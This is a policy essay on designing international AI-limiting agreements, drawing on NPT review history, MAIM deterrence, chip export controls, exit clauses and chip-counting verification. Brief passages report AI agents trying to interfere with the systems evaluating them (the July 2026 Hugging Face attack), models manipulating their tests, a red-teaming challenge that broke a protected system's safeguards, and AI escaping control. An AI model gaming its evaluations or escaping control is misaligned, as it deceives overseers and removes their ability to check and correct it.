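They consider an international monopoly as an alternative to limits that major powers would have to accept. An international body would hold the computing resources needed for the most advanced AI. No state would have enough computing power to train such systems itself, so inspectors would not have to work out what each state's training runs were for. The body would control supplies of advanced chips, much as the American planners of 1946 wanted an international authority to control uranium from the mine onwards. If the United States and the European Union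 pooled their resources, the body's lead might become so large that nobody would bother to compete.

This replaces trust in rivals with trust in one organisation, which a group of states might capture and use against everyone else. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect poorer countries in particular to hesitate. They suggest requiring several governments to approve each training run with their own digital keys, or building the data centres where any major power could attack them. Each power would then have what they call a "killswitch".

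### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a version of the killswitch without the international body. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They argue that if a rival were building an AI that could dominate a great power, that power would sabotage the project before it succeeded. If each side knows this, neither should try to build one. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and say that it already describes the position of the leading states.

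The threats escalate. A government might begin by spying on a rival's project, then use covert cyberattacks to spoil a training run, then attack power supplies openly, and finally bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and his colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research largely by themselves and improve very quickly.

The threat can deter only if each side can see roughly how far the other has got, knows what would provoke an attack, and believes that the attack would work. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore want governments to state their red lines, and to put data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. Emery-Xu and colleagues had pointed to a precedent in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which each side promised not to deliberately hide its weapons from the other's satellites and sensors. A similar promise could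 keep large data centres visible and vulnerable. But such a promise would be a reciprocal commitment, so even this form of deterrence may need an exchange to support it.

An invented example shows how reliable sabotage would have to be to deter a government from racing. Suppose the government values winning the race at 100 and holding back at 20, and would lose 10 if a rival wrecked its project. If *p* is the chance that the rival succeeds, racing is worth 100 − 110*p*, which is less than 20 only when *p* is above about 73%. A rival with an 80% chance of spotting the project in time and an 80% chance of then stopping it would succeed 64% of the time, so the government would race. If the two chances were equal, each would have to be about 85% to deter it.

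Critics doubt that states could reliably detect a rival's AI progress. Satellites can find a big data centre but not the algorithm running in it, and progress might come from a better method rather than more chips. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that an intelligence recursion would be a poor red line because rivals might not notice it in time to act. A nuclear missile strike, by contrast, would be obvious to everyone.

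MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence in its timing. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, it would have to attack first, on uncertain evidence, and its target might have nuclear weapons too. Leaders might reasonably doubt that anyone would do this, or they might fear it enough to hide their projects and harden their data centres. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor pushed Saddam Hussein into a larger and more secret weapons programme. Sabotage can delay a project, as the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites were meant to do, but the government may try again.

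Supporters can reply, as Scher and colleagues do about Protective Actions, that governments would act anyway, so it is better that they know the rules. This is a good argument for communicating clearly, but it doesn't show that the threats will produce restraint.

### Controls on chips

The United States already restrains AI development abroad through its control of the chip supply. Since October 2022 it has required licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. China did not agree to this and received nothing in return.

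The Commerce Department's rule of 16 November 2026 tightened these controls to target the chips that Chinese firms use in data centres abroad. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, although companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. A Brazilian company that wants to build its own data centre therefore needs Washington's permission to get chips that an American competitor can import into Brazil without a licence. In Verdier's terms, the rule raises the penalty without offering a new benefit.

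Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains that began in December 2025, relies more on benefits. On 15 November the United States signed the group's San Francisco Declaration with Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* describes it as a framework to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure and strengthen trusted supply chains. A partner that guards American technology carefully should find it easier to obtain more, though Asianet Newsable mentions no explicit condition to this effect.

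Singapore's experience suggests that a partner can count on very little. The day after Singapore signed the declaration, the Commerce Department put it on the list of countries that need licences for advanced chips. The Netherlands and Taiwan, whose companies are the hardest in the supply chain to replace, are not among the ten signatories.

American policy is also less consistent than a theory of great-power interest would suggest. Trump said that month that the United States might sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones existed. Head Topics also reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was frustrated that the Commerce Department had delayed other restrictions. Washington has no domestic consensus on chips comparable to the one it had on nuclear policy. Bell et al. (2023) credit the success of American nuclear policy partly to military and economic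 power, but also to that consensus, which made American commitments credible over the long term.

### The American case for a free hand

Trump opposed agreed limits in a speech to the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation group (APEC) in Shenzhen. He called "superintelligence", or SI, the greatest technological transformation since the Industrial Revolution, and said that Americans had invented it, led the world in it, and were spreading prosperity with it. He described it as "almost completely good" with "some bad elements" that people had to manage very carefully. But he said "we oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", and that the United States would not allow it (Asianet Newsable).

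His argument was about growth and who decides. He thought the United States was already enjoying enormous benefits, which could be put at risk if foreign governments had a say over its AI industry. He did not claim that AI is harmless, so he could consistently accept the September dialogue with China, which commits nobody to a limit.

A leading state has other reasons to avoid limits. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare a technology race to John Rawls's veil of ignorance. A government that doesn't know whether it will win has reason to agree to rules that protect the losers, but it becomes less interested as it grows more confident of winning. They also explain why reciprocity may fail: a cheated party can normally retaliate in the next round, but a single breach in AI might give the cheat such an advantage that there would be no next round. A government that fears this would rather have the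 capability itself.

Safety is another argument for keeping a large lead. A shared limit would keep several competitors close together, each tempted to cut corners or quietly overtake the others. A country far ahead could be careful without losing its lead, but it might not be, since its companies also compete with each other.

All these arguments are weaker if the leader overestimates its lead. President Truman insisted that the Soviet Union would never build an atomic bomb, although the physicist Robert Oppenheimer told him that it soon would. The Soviets tested one in August 1949, ending a monopoly that may have been the best bargaining position the United States would ever have.

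### What imposed restraint costs

Defenders of an exchange reply that a country under pressure has strong reason to evade the rules and no duty to help enforce them. Washington wrote the November rule, for example, because Chinese companies were using chips abroad that they could not buy at home. Others smuggle chips into China. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips the previous year, with a best guess of 140,000. The range is wide because American officials cannot inspect Chinese data centres. An agreement would not end cheating, but it could allow inspections and give China obligations of its own.

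Pressure also encourages rivals to make their own substitutes, as the nuclear powers learned from their allies. The United States cut Britain off from nuclear cooperation in 1946, and Britain tested its own bomb six years later. In June 1959 the Soviet Union refused to give China a prototype bomb it had promised. China built one by 1964, and its engineers code-named the project 596, after the year and month of the refusal.

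In August 2023, the Chinese company Huawei surprised American officials with a phone whose advanced processor was made in a Chinese factory despite American export controls. The controls probably sped up the growth of China's chip industry, but the Chinese government had already published its plans for self-sufficiency in 2015. China has not caught up, and if the leading American developers really do have about sixteen times as much compute as their Chinese rivals, the controls are probably still slowing it down. But as China replaces American technology with its own, Washington may have less to withhold later.

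Resentment is harder to measure, but it can turn into retaliation. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied with the November rule and threatened countermeasures, according to Head Topics. China had carried out such a threat before. In late September 2025, the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. Ten days later, China announced sweeping controls on rare earths. Manufacturers around the world need these for magnets and electronics, and China refines most of them. At the end of October, Trump and Xi agreed that each side would suspend its new measure for a year as part of a wider trade truce. The two governments have since extended the truce until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

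## How reviews and exit clauses can be designed

The trade truce between Washington and Beijing lapses unless both governments renew it, so each regularly gets a chance to ask for something in return. Under the NPT, the non-nuclear states had one such chance, in 1995, when the treaty's first 25 years ran out. They agreed to extend it indefinitely in return for better reviews, and the record of those reviews is probably the best evidence of how much reviews can help the weaker side.

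### What the non-nuclear states got in 1995

Of the treaty's 178 parties, 175 attended the conference in New York, according to the Acronym Institute (1995), a British disarmament group. Canada had won support from more than a hundred of them for a proposal to make the treaty permanent. Indonesia and several other developing countries wanted to renew it for 25 years at a time, so that the nuclear powers would always face another vote. Many non-aligned governments feared that a permanent treaty would let the nuclear powers keep their arsenals for ever without answering to anyone, according to Kimball and Rydell's *The NPT in 1995* (2020).

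Canada's side would have won a vote, since a simple majority could decide the matter. It preferred not to hold one because a split would have shown how many members objected. The Acronym Institute thought that as many as a third of the parties would have refused to agree without something in return. Indonesia and South Africa used that reluctance to get a package.

The parties agreed to hold a review conference every five years, with a ten-day preparatory meeting in each of the three years before it. They also agreed on disarmament aims that included finishing a test ban by 1996, negotiating a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" by the nuclear powers to reduce their arsenals. A separate resolution supported a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, because Egypt and other Arab states had made their agreement depend on progress there,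 as the Acronym Institute explains. The conference's president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, could then tell delegates that it was "clear that a majority exists" for extension, according to the United Nations record (1995). The conference made the treaty permanent without a vote.

The two halves of this trade were unequal. The extension was legally binding and had no end date. The Acronym Institute describes the package as "politically binding", so a government that ignored the list of aims would break no law. A Canadian ambassador called the goal "permanence with accountability", but while the nuclear powers got permanence that day, the non-nuclear states had to wait for later reviews to seek accountability.

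The non-nuclear states may not have given up much leverage, though. Letting the treaty lapse to punish the nuclear powers would also have freed their own neighbours to build the bomb, so the nuclear powers might reasonably have doubted the threat.

### The steps of 2000 and the plan of 2010

At the next conference, in 2000, the parties agreed on thirteen practical steps, including an "unequivocal undertaking" by the nuclear powers to eliminate their arsenals. In 2010 they added an action plan with 22 points on disarmament. The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints both texts, and the table compares some of the more specific promises with what followed.

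| Promise | Year | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bring the test-ban treaty into force | 2000 | Still not in force |
| Start talks on banning nuclear material for weapons, and aim to finish within five years | 2000 | Talks have never got going |
| Preserve and strengthen the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 2000 | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Bring START II into force | 2000 | It never took effect |
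| Bring New START into force | 2010 | In force from 2011 to 2026 |
| Report on disarmament efforts in 2014 | 2010 | All five nuclear powers filed reports |
| Hold a conference in 2012 on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction | 2010 | The planned meeting never took place |

The nuclear powers kept the promises that were easiest for them to keep. The United States and Russia had already signed New START a month before the 2010 conference, and submitting a report committed them to nothing further. The review did not protect promises that got in the way of something a nuclear power wanted, as the missile-defence treaty did for the United States. In 2005 the American delegation would not reaffirm the steps of 2000, which helps explain why that year's conference ended without an agreed document.

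The parties also found it easier to agree on future steps than on their past conduct. The 1995 conference made the treaty permanent but could not agree on a declaration about the previous five years. In 2010 the delegates adopted the action plan but only "took note" of the chapter on past conduct, and a footnote made the president alone responsible for it. A review conference can therefore succeed by adding promises without judging whether the parties kept the old ones.

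### How one dispute can sink a conference

The last three NPT review conferences failed to agree on anything substantive. In 2015 the United States blocked the text over a proposal for another attempt at the Middle East conference. In 2022 Russia objected to references to Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which Russian troops were occupying. In 2026 the main obstacle was a sentence that Iran could never "seek, develop or acquire" nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). American delegates insisted on criticizing Iran, which rejected the criticism and complained that the drafters had dropped a condemnation of American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites.

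A review conference normally produces a single final document covering everything from warheads to power stations, and adopts it only if no party objects. A government that objects to one paragraph can therefore block the whole document. The rules of procedure allow a two-thirds vote on substance once efforts at consensus have failed, but the parties have never used it to adopt a final document. A nuclear power that wants to avoid scrutiny may benefit from another country's objection, because a failed conference makes no finding against anyone.

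Requiring consensus can also hide who was responsible for a failure to agree. Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese diplomat who presided over the 2026 nuclear treaty conference, said that no state had blocked agreement, because he had seen that there was no consensus and had not put the document forward. Outlook India's *UN Nuclear Treaty Conference Ends Without Consensus* describes how the United States and Iran then blamed each other.

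Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that a single regional issue deadlocked each of the three conferences, and that future ones should not focus on such issues even if they cannot ignore them. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) describes wider disagreement. Russia alone blocked agreement in 2022, but in 2026 several countries were ready to do so, and the nuclear powers were unwilling to talk seriously about disarmament. Viet also mentioned difficulties with more than one part of the text. If Chatham House is right, dropping the sentence on Iran might only have exposed another disagreement. In November, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found the parties divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

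Drafters respond to the risk of a veto by removing whatever anyone dislikes. By the last day of the 2026 talks, they had cut a statement that Iran was not complying with its obligations and every expression of concern about North Korea's weapons, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Even if the talks had succeeded, the final document would have contained little to hold anyone to.

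Voting would have avoided the deadlock, but the outvoted states would not have consented to the result. When 122 states adopted the nuclear prohibition treaty in 2017, they did not bind any nuclear power. The thirteen steps were useful to non-nuclear states because Washington and Moscow had accepted them, and diplomats could quote them back to both governments.

### Votes that change a limit

The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has a more effective arrangement. Panels of scientists, engineers and economists assess the evidence at least every four years. The parties can then adjust the limits on any chemical the protocol already covers. If they try and fail to reach consensus, they can decide by a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the others. The new limit binds every party about six months later, even those that voted against it, and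 no parliament has to ratify it. Adding a new chemical requires an ordinary amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

In 1992 the parties to the Montreal Protocol moved the rich countries' deadline for phasing out the main ozone-destroying gases from 2000 to 1996. They have made such adjustments by consensus, but they could outvote a government that objects, which gives it a reason to bargain.

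This procedure would suit a compute threshold, which is also a number that experts can revise as the evidence changes. The double majority would be harder to copy because there are only two leading states. A majority of two is both of them, so Washington and Beijing would each keep a veto. The non-possessing states would still gain something, because changing the limit would also require most of their votes, whereas under MIRI's draft the two leading states could change the limits without them.

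### Who should do the reviewing

Under the NPT, experts review the states without nuclear weapons, while diplomats review the five nuclear powers. According to NTI, an American group that works on nuclear risks, the IAEA's board has found six countries in breach of their safeguards agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Nobody has a mandate to make a comparable finding about the nuclear powers, so a complaint against one of them remains the opinion of the government that made it.

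The Paris Agreement on climate change is the best-known example of pledge and review, in which each party sets its own commitment and the parties review them all at intervals. Technical experts examine each country's progress towards its pledge. Every five years, governments take stock of how far all the pledges together would limit warming. At the end of the first stocktake, in Dubai in December 2023, governments agreed that the world was off course and called for a transition away from fossil fuels, but did not name the countries that had done too little.

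That reticence helps keep almost every government taking part, but it also makes the result easy to ignore. New pledges were due in February 2025, but only 57 of 194 parties had submitted one by September, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a study of how an AI agreement might end. A collective stocktake would work differently for AI because there are only two leading states, so everyone could tell whom a bad result referred to. Governments would presumably fight over that result as they do over paragraphs on Iran.

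### A laboratory test of pledge and review

Shortly before the Paris conference, the economist Barrett (2015) remarked that a review with no penalties is in theory "cheap talk" and shouldn't change anyone's behaviour, but he noted that people in earlier experiments had responded to others' approval. *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) tested whether such a review changes behaviour, using 195 students at the University of Magdeburg in groups of five.

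Each player had five black chips worth 10 cents each and fifteen red chips worth €1 each, and could keep or contribute them. Every chip contributed, of either colour, paid each of the five players 5 cents. If the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, a disaster was certain to cost each player €20. Above 50, the risk fell steadily, reaching zero only if the group contributed all 100.

A group had only 25 black chips, so it could not reduce the risk without giving up red ones. Each chip beyond the first 50 cut the risk by two percentage points, which was worth 40 cents to every player. Including the 5-cent payment, a red chip past that point was worth €2.25 to the group but only 45 cents to the player who gave up a euro for it. Each player would end up with €24 if everyone cooperated fully, but could expect only €14.50 if everyone acted in their own interest.

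The players first proposed a target for the group, then pledged individual amounts, then contributed in two rounds. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding. Some groups had no review. In the others, players graded one another from 1 (best) to 6 (worst), either after the pledges, between the two rounds or at the end.

Reviews affected promises more than contributions. Groups chose significantly higher targets when the grading came after the pledges or at the end, and they pledged somewhat more in all three versions. When the grading came after the pledges or between the rounds, contributions did not differ significantly from those of groups without a review. When it came at the end, contributions were 19% higher, a difference of borderline statistical significance, and the average risk of disaster fell from 84% to 62%. Whatever the timing, groups on average pledged less than their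 target and contributed less than they had pledged.

The grades suggest that a review should wait until there is some behavior to judge. When players graded each other right after pledging, the average was 2.1 (lower is better), and those who had pledged the most got the best grades. At the end, the average had worsened to 3.6, and players gave worse grades to those who had promised a lot and contributed little.

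One or two free riders could cause a group to fail. Barrett and Dannenberg defined a free rider as anyone who contributed five chips or fewer in the first round. The eleven most successful groups had one free rider in total, while the six that made disaster certain averaged 1.66 each. Other players saw the low contributions and cut their own in the second round. An AI agreement between two leading states, or three leading developers, would be even more vulnerable to a free rider.

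The experiment is only a rough guide to how governments would behave. The students could see exactly what everyone had contributed, they played for money only once, and nobody could withhold anything from a player with bad grades. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that negotiators should keep pledge and review but add other measures.

### How long the wait should be

If the weaker side can leave, the timing of a review matters more than it did for the students. Suppose the weaker side responds to a broken promise only at the next review, *T* years away, by leaving permanently. Let *k* be what the stronger side gives up each year by keeping its promise, and *ℓ* what it loses each year once the weaker side has left. The discount factor *δ* measures how much the stronger side cares about the future. At *δ* = 0.8, a loss next year counts for 80% as much as the same loss now.

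By breaking its promise today, the stronger side saves *k* every year from now on, which is worth k/(1 − δ) in total. From year *T* it loses *ℓ* every year, which is worth δᵀℓ/(1 − δ). It therefore keeps its promise when

k ≤ δᵀℓ.

| Years until the review | Highest yearly cost at which the promise holds (δ = 0.8) | Doublings in that time, at one every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80ℓ | 3 |
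| 3 | 0.51ℓ | 9 |
| 5 | 0.33ℓ | 15 |

In the invented example used for the critics of the nuclear bargain, the stronger side valued the weaker side's restraint at 6 and what it would give up by keeping its own promise at 5. If those are yearly amounts, an annual review supports the promise only if keeping it means giving up 4.8 or less, so it falls just short. A review every six months raises that limit to 5.4, which is enough.

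The last column of the table, which uses the recent doubling time for the length of task AI can complete, also suggests that a leader that is pulling ahead may care less each year about what the others do. If *ℓ* shrank by a fifth every year, the limits would fall to about 0.36, 0.15 and 0.06 of *ℓ*'s starting value. A five-yearly review would secure only promises that require almost no sacrifice from the leader.

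If reviews were very frequent, diplomats would barely finish one before they had to prepare the next, and they might have little new conduct to judge. As a compromise, MIRI's draft schedules a conference of all members every three years. The agreement should slow AI down, so there would probably be fewer than nine doublings between conferences. The conference would be most useful to countries without a seat on the council, which could object to how the United States and China were running the agreement but could not overrule them.

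### Reviews that start when something happens

The parties could also agree in advance on events that would trigger a review, or even a pause, regardless of the schedule. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes something similar. Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks the two governments will never agree on how fast AI should advance but might agree on when to slow down. Developers would have to slow or pause specified work before reaching a dangerous capability if certain warning signs showed that it was approaching faster than the safeguards against it.

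Her examples include rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests, and unusual jumps in the use of computing power. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 would probably have counted, since she notes that the agents tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. But "rapid" and "unusual" would need numerical thresholds, or each government could decide for itself whether it had seen a warning.

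In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers can release a green model with routine precautions and a yellow one under tighter control, but they should suspend development or release of a red one. This scale might help in a treaty, because the yellow zone would let the parties start talking before anyone has to stop. American developers use comparable levels, so China and the United States would not be starting from nothing. However, developers that grade their own models have an interest in the result.

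The parties would also have to settle who must stop when a model shows a warning sign. If only that model's developer had to stop, it would fall behind its rivals by reporting honestly. If everyone had to stop, the developer would lose less ground by reporting honestly, but a government might be reluctant to halt its own companies because of a mistake in the other country.

If the parties must agree that a trigger has been met, the government concerned can block agreement, as can happen at an NPT conference. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem for inspections by letting them go ahead unless its council votes to stop them. A pause could work in the same way, starting when the reviewers find that the trigger has been met and continuing until the parties vote to lift it. That would give technical reviewers a great deal of power, and both leading states would want to choose them.

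### When limits should loosen or lapse

A limit on AI also needs a way to end, because a permanent one would block the technology's benefits even after researchers had made it safe. Finke surveyed eight international agreements and found that none specified the conditions under which it would have achieved its purpose and could lapse. Their exit terms mostly covered parties that wanted to leave early.

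| Agreement | Duration | Notice of withdrawal | Who has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Until at least the end of 1936 | 2 years | Japan |
| NPT (1968) | 25 years, then indefinite | 3 months | North Korea (disputed) |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | 6 months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | 3 months | Nobody |
| Vienna Convention (1985) and Montreal Protocol (1987) | No end date | 1 year, after the first four years | Nobody |
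| START I (1991) | 15 years, renewable | 6 months | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | No end date | 1 year, after the first three years | United States, twice |
| Nuclear prohibition treaty (2017) | Unlimited | 12 months, and not during a war | Nobody |

Finke proposes to fill the gap with relaxation conditions, which loosen an agreement's limits once they are met, for instance by raising a compute threshold. In rating the options, he gives the most weight to how accurately they track the danger. He also considers how easily the parties could verify them, how much freedom they leave governments, and whether earlier treaties provide a precedent.

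A fixed end date is easy to verify and has many precedents, but reaching it wouldn't show whether AI had become safe. Developers who expected the limits to lapse could also use the last years to prepare to race. A period without AI accidents would be some evidence of safety, but only for AI under the limits, and someone who wanted to keep the limits might cause an accident on purpose.

Finke gives a high mark for accuracy only to progress in preparedness, meaning better safety research and plans for dangers such as cyberattacks and sudden job losses. But it is hard to decide how much progress is enough. In one experiment he describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system give harmful answers, and none of them succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If the parties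 to a treaty had taken the first result as proof of safety, they would have raised the limit too soon.

Because nobody can yet write good conditions for relaxing the limits, Finke would postpone writing them. His agreement would limit training from the start and last five years, during which a new organisation would draft the conditions. These would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse, and severe harm to society. If the parties couldn't agree on the draft, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Finke borrows the idea of settling details later from the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, but that convention also postponed the limits themselves, which he thinks would be too slow for AI.

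The weak point is that the limits lapse if the parties agree on nothing. Ending the NPT in 1995 would have released the non-nuclear states from their limits, which gave their votes value. Ending Finke's agreement would mainly release the leading states, which would have given up the most. A leader that wanted to start racing again could reject every draft for five years and refuse the extension. Finke suggests that a chosen group of signatories, rather than all of them, could approve the conditions, but this would help only if that leader had no veto within the group.

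Negotiators could have the leaders' limits continue until the parties agreed to relax them, but let the weaker side's promises lapse unless it renewed them. This would give the weaker side the recurring choice that Indonesia wanted in 1995. The leaders would have little reason to accept this arrangement unless they badly wanted the weaker side's restraint.

### How much notice a leaver should give

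MIRI's draft would last indefinitely and require a country to give twelve months' notice before leaving. Finke recommends four months because he worries about a different country.

Scher and colleagues worry that if a government quit the agreement to build superintelligence, others might follow it into a race. They want a year's notice, during which the departing member would help the remaining members confirm that it was not preparing to build superintelligence. This should make the remaining members less likely to attack its data centres. The Outer Space Treaty also requires a year's notice, but Scher and colleagues say they did not readily find a precedent for the reassurance measures. They would also make leaving less useful, since the remaining members would still not allow a former member to build superintelligence.

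Finke sets the notice period for withdrawal at about four months, the fastest time in which a frontier data centre has been built so far. He worries that a country outside the treaty could obtain enough chips to train a model at the treaty's limit and begin building a data centre. Members would then need to withdraw in time to stay ahead. The notice period is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study he cites. If no outsider could realistically build frontier AI, he would leave out the withdrawal clause altogether.

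Even without an exit clause, a government can sometimes withdraw under the general law of treaties because circumstances have fundamentally changed. Finke thinks an outsider about to overtake the members might qualify as such a change. With an exit clause, everyone at least knows how much warning to expect.

A long notice period protects the members against a leader that quits, but it also delays when a disappointed weaker state can stop keeping its side of the bargain. Neither proposal discusses this disadvantage. In the illustration above, with a review every year, the stronger side keeps a promise whose burden is up to 0.80*ℓ* if the weaker side can leave at once. Four months' notice lowers this limit to 0.74*ℓ*, and twelve months' notice lowers it to 0.64*ℓ*. With a review every three years, as in MIRI's draft, twelve months' notice lowers the limit from 0.51*ℓ* to 0.41*ℓ*.

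The notice period can differ between members. If the United States left an AI agreement, the other members would have good reason to want a year's warning. Brazil could give shorter notice, perhaps four months, because it could not threaten them with a frontier model even within a year.

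## Whether each side can check the other

The right to call a review or leave an agreement is of little use to a state that cannot tell whether the other side has kept its promise. Under the NPT, inspectors check the states that gave up nuclear weapons, but nobody verifies that the promise those states got in return is being kept.

A government declares how much uranium and plutonium it has, and where. IAEA inspectors compare the declaration with what they find, seal containers, and leave cameras running between visits. They look for a missing "significant quantity", roughly enough for a first bomb: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. If the material is ready for use in a weapon, they aim to notice its loss within about a month.

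None of this covers the nuclear powers' warheads, since their voluntary offers extend only to civil plants. American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases under the START treaties, but they reported to their own governments. Mexico, which had proposed the good-faith clause, could read the totals the two governments published but could not send anyone to check them.

Safeguards can also miss undeclared work. In the 1980s IAEA inspectors visited the sites that Iraq had declared and missed a secret weapons programme. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) blames this partly on the agency's focus on individual facilities. The agency has since drawn on a much wider range of information about each country. Even so, an Iranian opposition group, rather than the inspectors, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, as Wasil and colleagues recount.

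If all countries accepted the same AI inspections, most of the burden would fall on the leading states. A country with few advanced chips can show fairly easily that it isn't training a frontier model. The United States has millions of chips doing lawful work and would have to show that none of them was helping to train a banned model. This would reverse the arrangement in the NPT, where the burden of inspection falls mostly on states without nuclear weapons. The leading states would also have more to hide from inspectors than most countries.

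### Inspection and espionage

Governments agree to limit arms less often than one would expect, given how expensive arms races are. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that governments refuse inspections thorough enough to rule out cheating because the other side's inspectors might also see things that would help it in a war, such as the layout of a base or a shortage of ammunition. The usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, is incomplete in their view because a government could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere.

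In their model, inspection has to be good enough to deter cheating, but not so revealing that the inspecting side would rather use what it has learned than keep the deal. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how these two limits can conflict. Suppose a government would gain 30 if it secretly built a banned weapon, and would lose 1 by trying. If the other side found out, the government would also lose the benefits of the deal, worth 10. The other side always discovers a finished weapon, and inspectors may catch an unfinished one.

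If the attempt has a 20% chance of success in a given period, cheating brings an expected gain of 5 (0.2 × 30 − 1). The chance of discovery must then be at least 50%, so inspectors must catch 37.5% of unfinished attempts. If the chance of success is 30%, the expected gain is 8, and inspectors must catch about 71%. Suppose that any access good enough to catch more than 60% would also expose the inspected country to attack. A deal would then be possible when the chance of success is 20%, but not when it is 30%. Rapid progress in AI makes a deal harder to reach, because a secret project is more likely to succeed before anyone notices it.

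Iraq is the starkest of their historical cases. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had concealed the programmes also ran his personal security, and he lived in some of the palaces that inspectors wanted to search. The United States was supporting plots to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. So he had good reason to keep inspectors out even with no weapons to hide, but officials in Washington took his refusals as evidence that he had weapons.

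Between the world wars, governments managed to limit battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but failed to limit armies or aircraft. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how little war material it had.

The two superpowers found a way round the problem in the 1987 treaty that eliminated their land-based intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators first demanded "anytime, anywhere" inspections, then realised they didn't want Soviet inspectors in American factories. They settled for much narrower access, including a sensor at a factory exit that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

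AI developers' secrets are unusually easy to carry away. Someone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, has the model itself, whereas an inspector who examines a warhead does not acquire it. A valuable training method may fit on a page of notes.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that this worry is exaggerated. It proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's AI companies and could read, but not change, the companies' messages, code and computing records. The companies already log most of this for their own use. The commentary argues that sharing it would do them little harm, because rivals already learn their methods through hacking, bribery, published research and staff who change jobs.

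That may be true of many training methods. However, Chinese developers remain months behind. Their shortage of chips is probably part of the reason, but the gap would be harder to explain if rivals already learned nearly everything. Full access would also expose any work the companies do for their own governments. Negotiators could exclude military projects, as they excluded some factories in 1987, but then a government could move its banned work into an excluded project.

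### Counting chips

Advanced chips are the easiest part of AI development to count, because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributes about 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that about a million chips would still be unaccounted for after further work. That is about 5% of the total, enough to fill a hundred data centres with 10,000 chips each.

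American officials and exporters already keep some of the records a treaty would need. Avellar and Grunewald rate checks of invoices and shipping papers as fairly well established but not very effective, since smugglers can forge documents and hide behind shell companies. Chips also become harder to trace once distributors sell them to small resellers. A worldwide register of chips and their owners is still only a proposal.

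A chip can also help to prove where it is. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a message from a server within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. Engineers have built a rough prototype for Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia is developing its own version. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost of a worldwide network of servers at no more than $12.5 million a year. But an owner could make a chip's location less certain by delaying its replies, or use a fast private line to make it seem closer than it is. The method also doesn't work on a chip stored in a warehouse.

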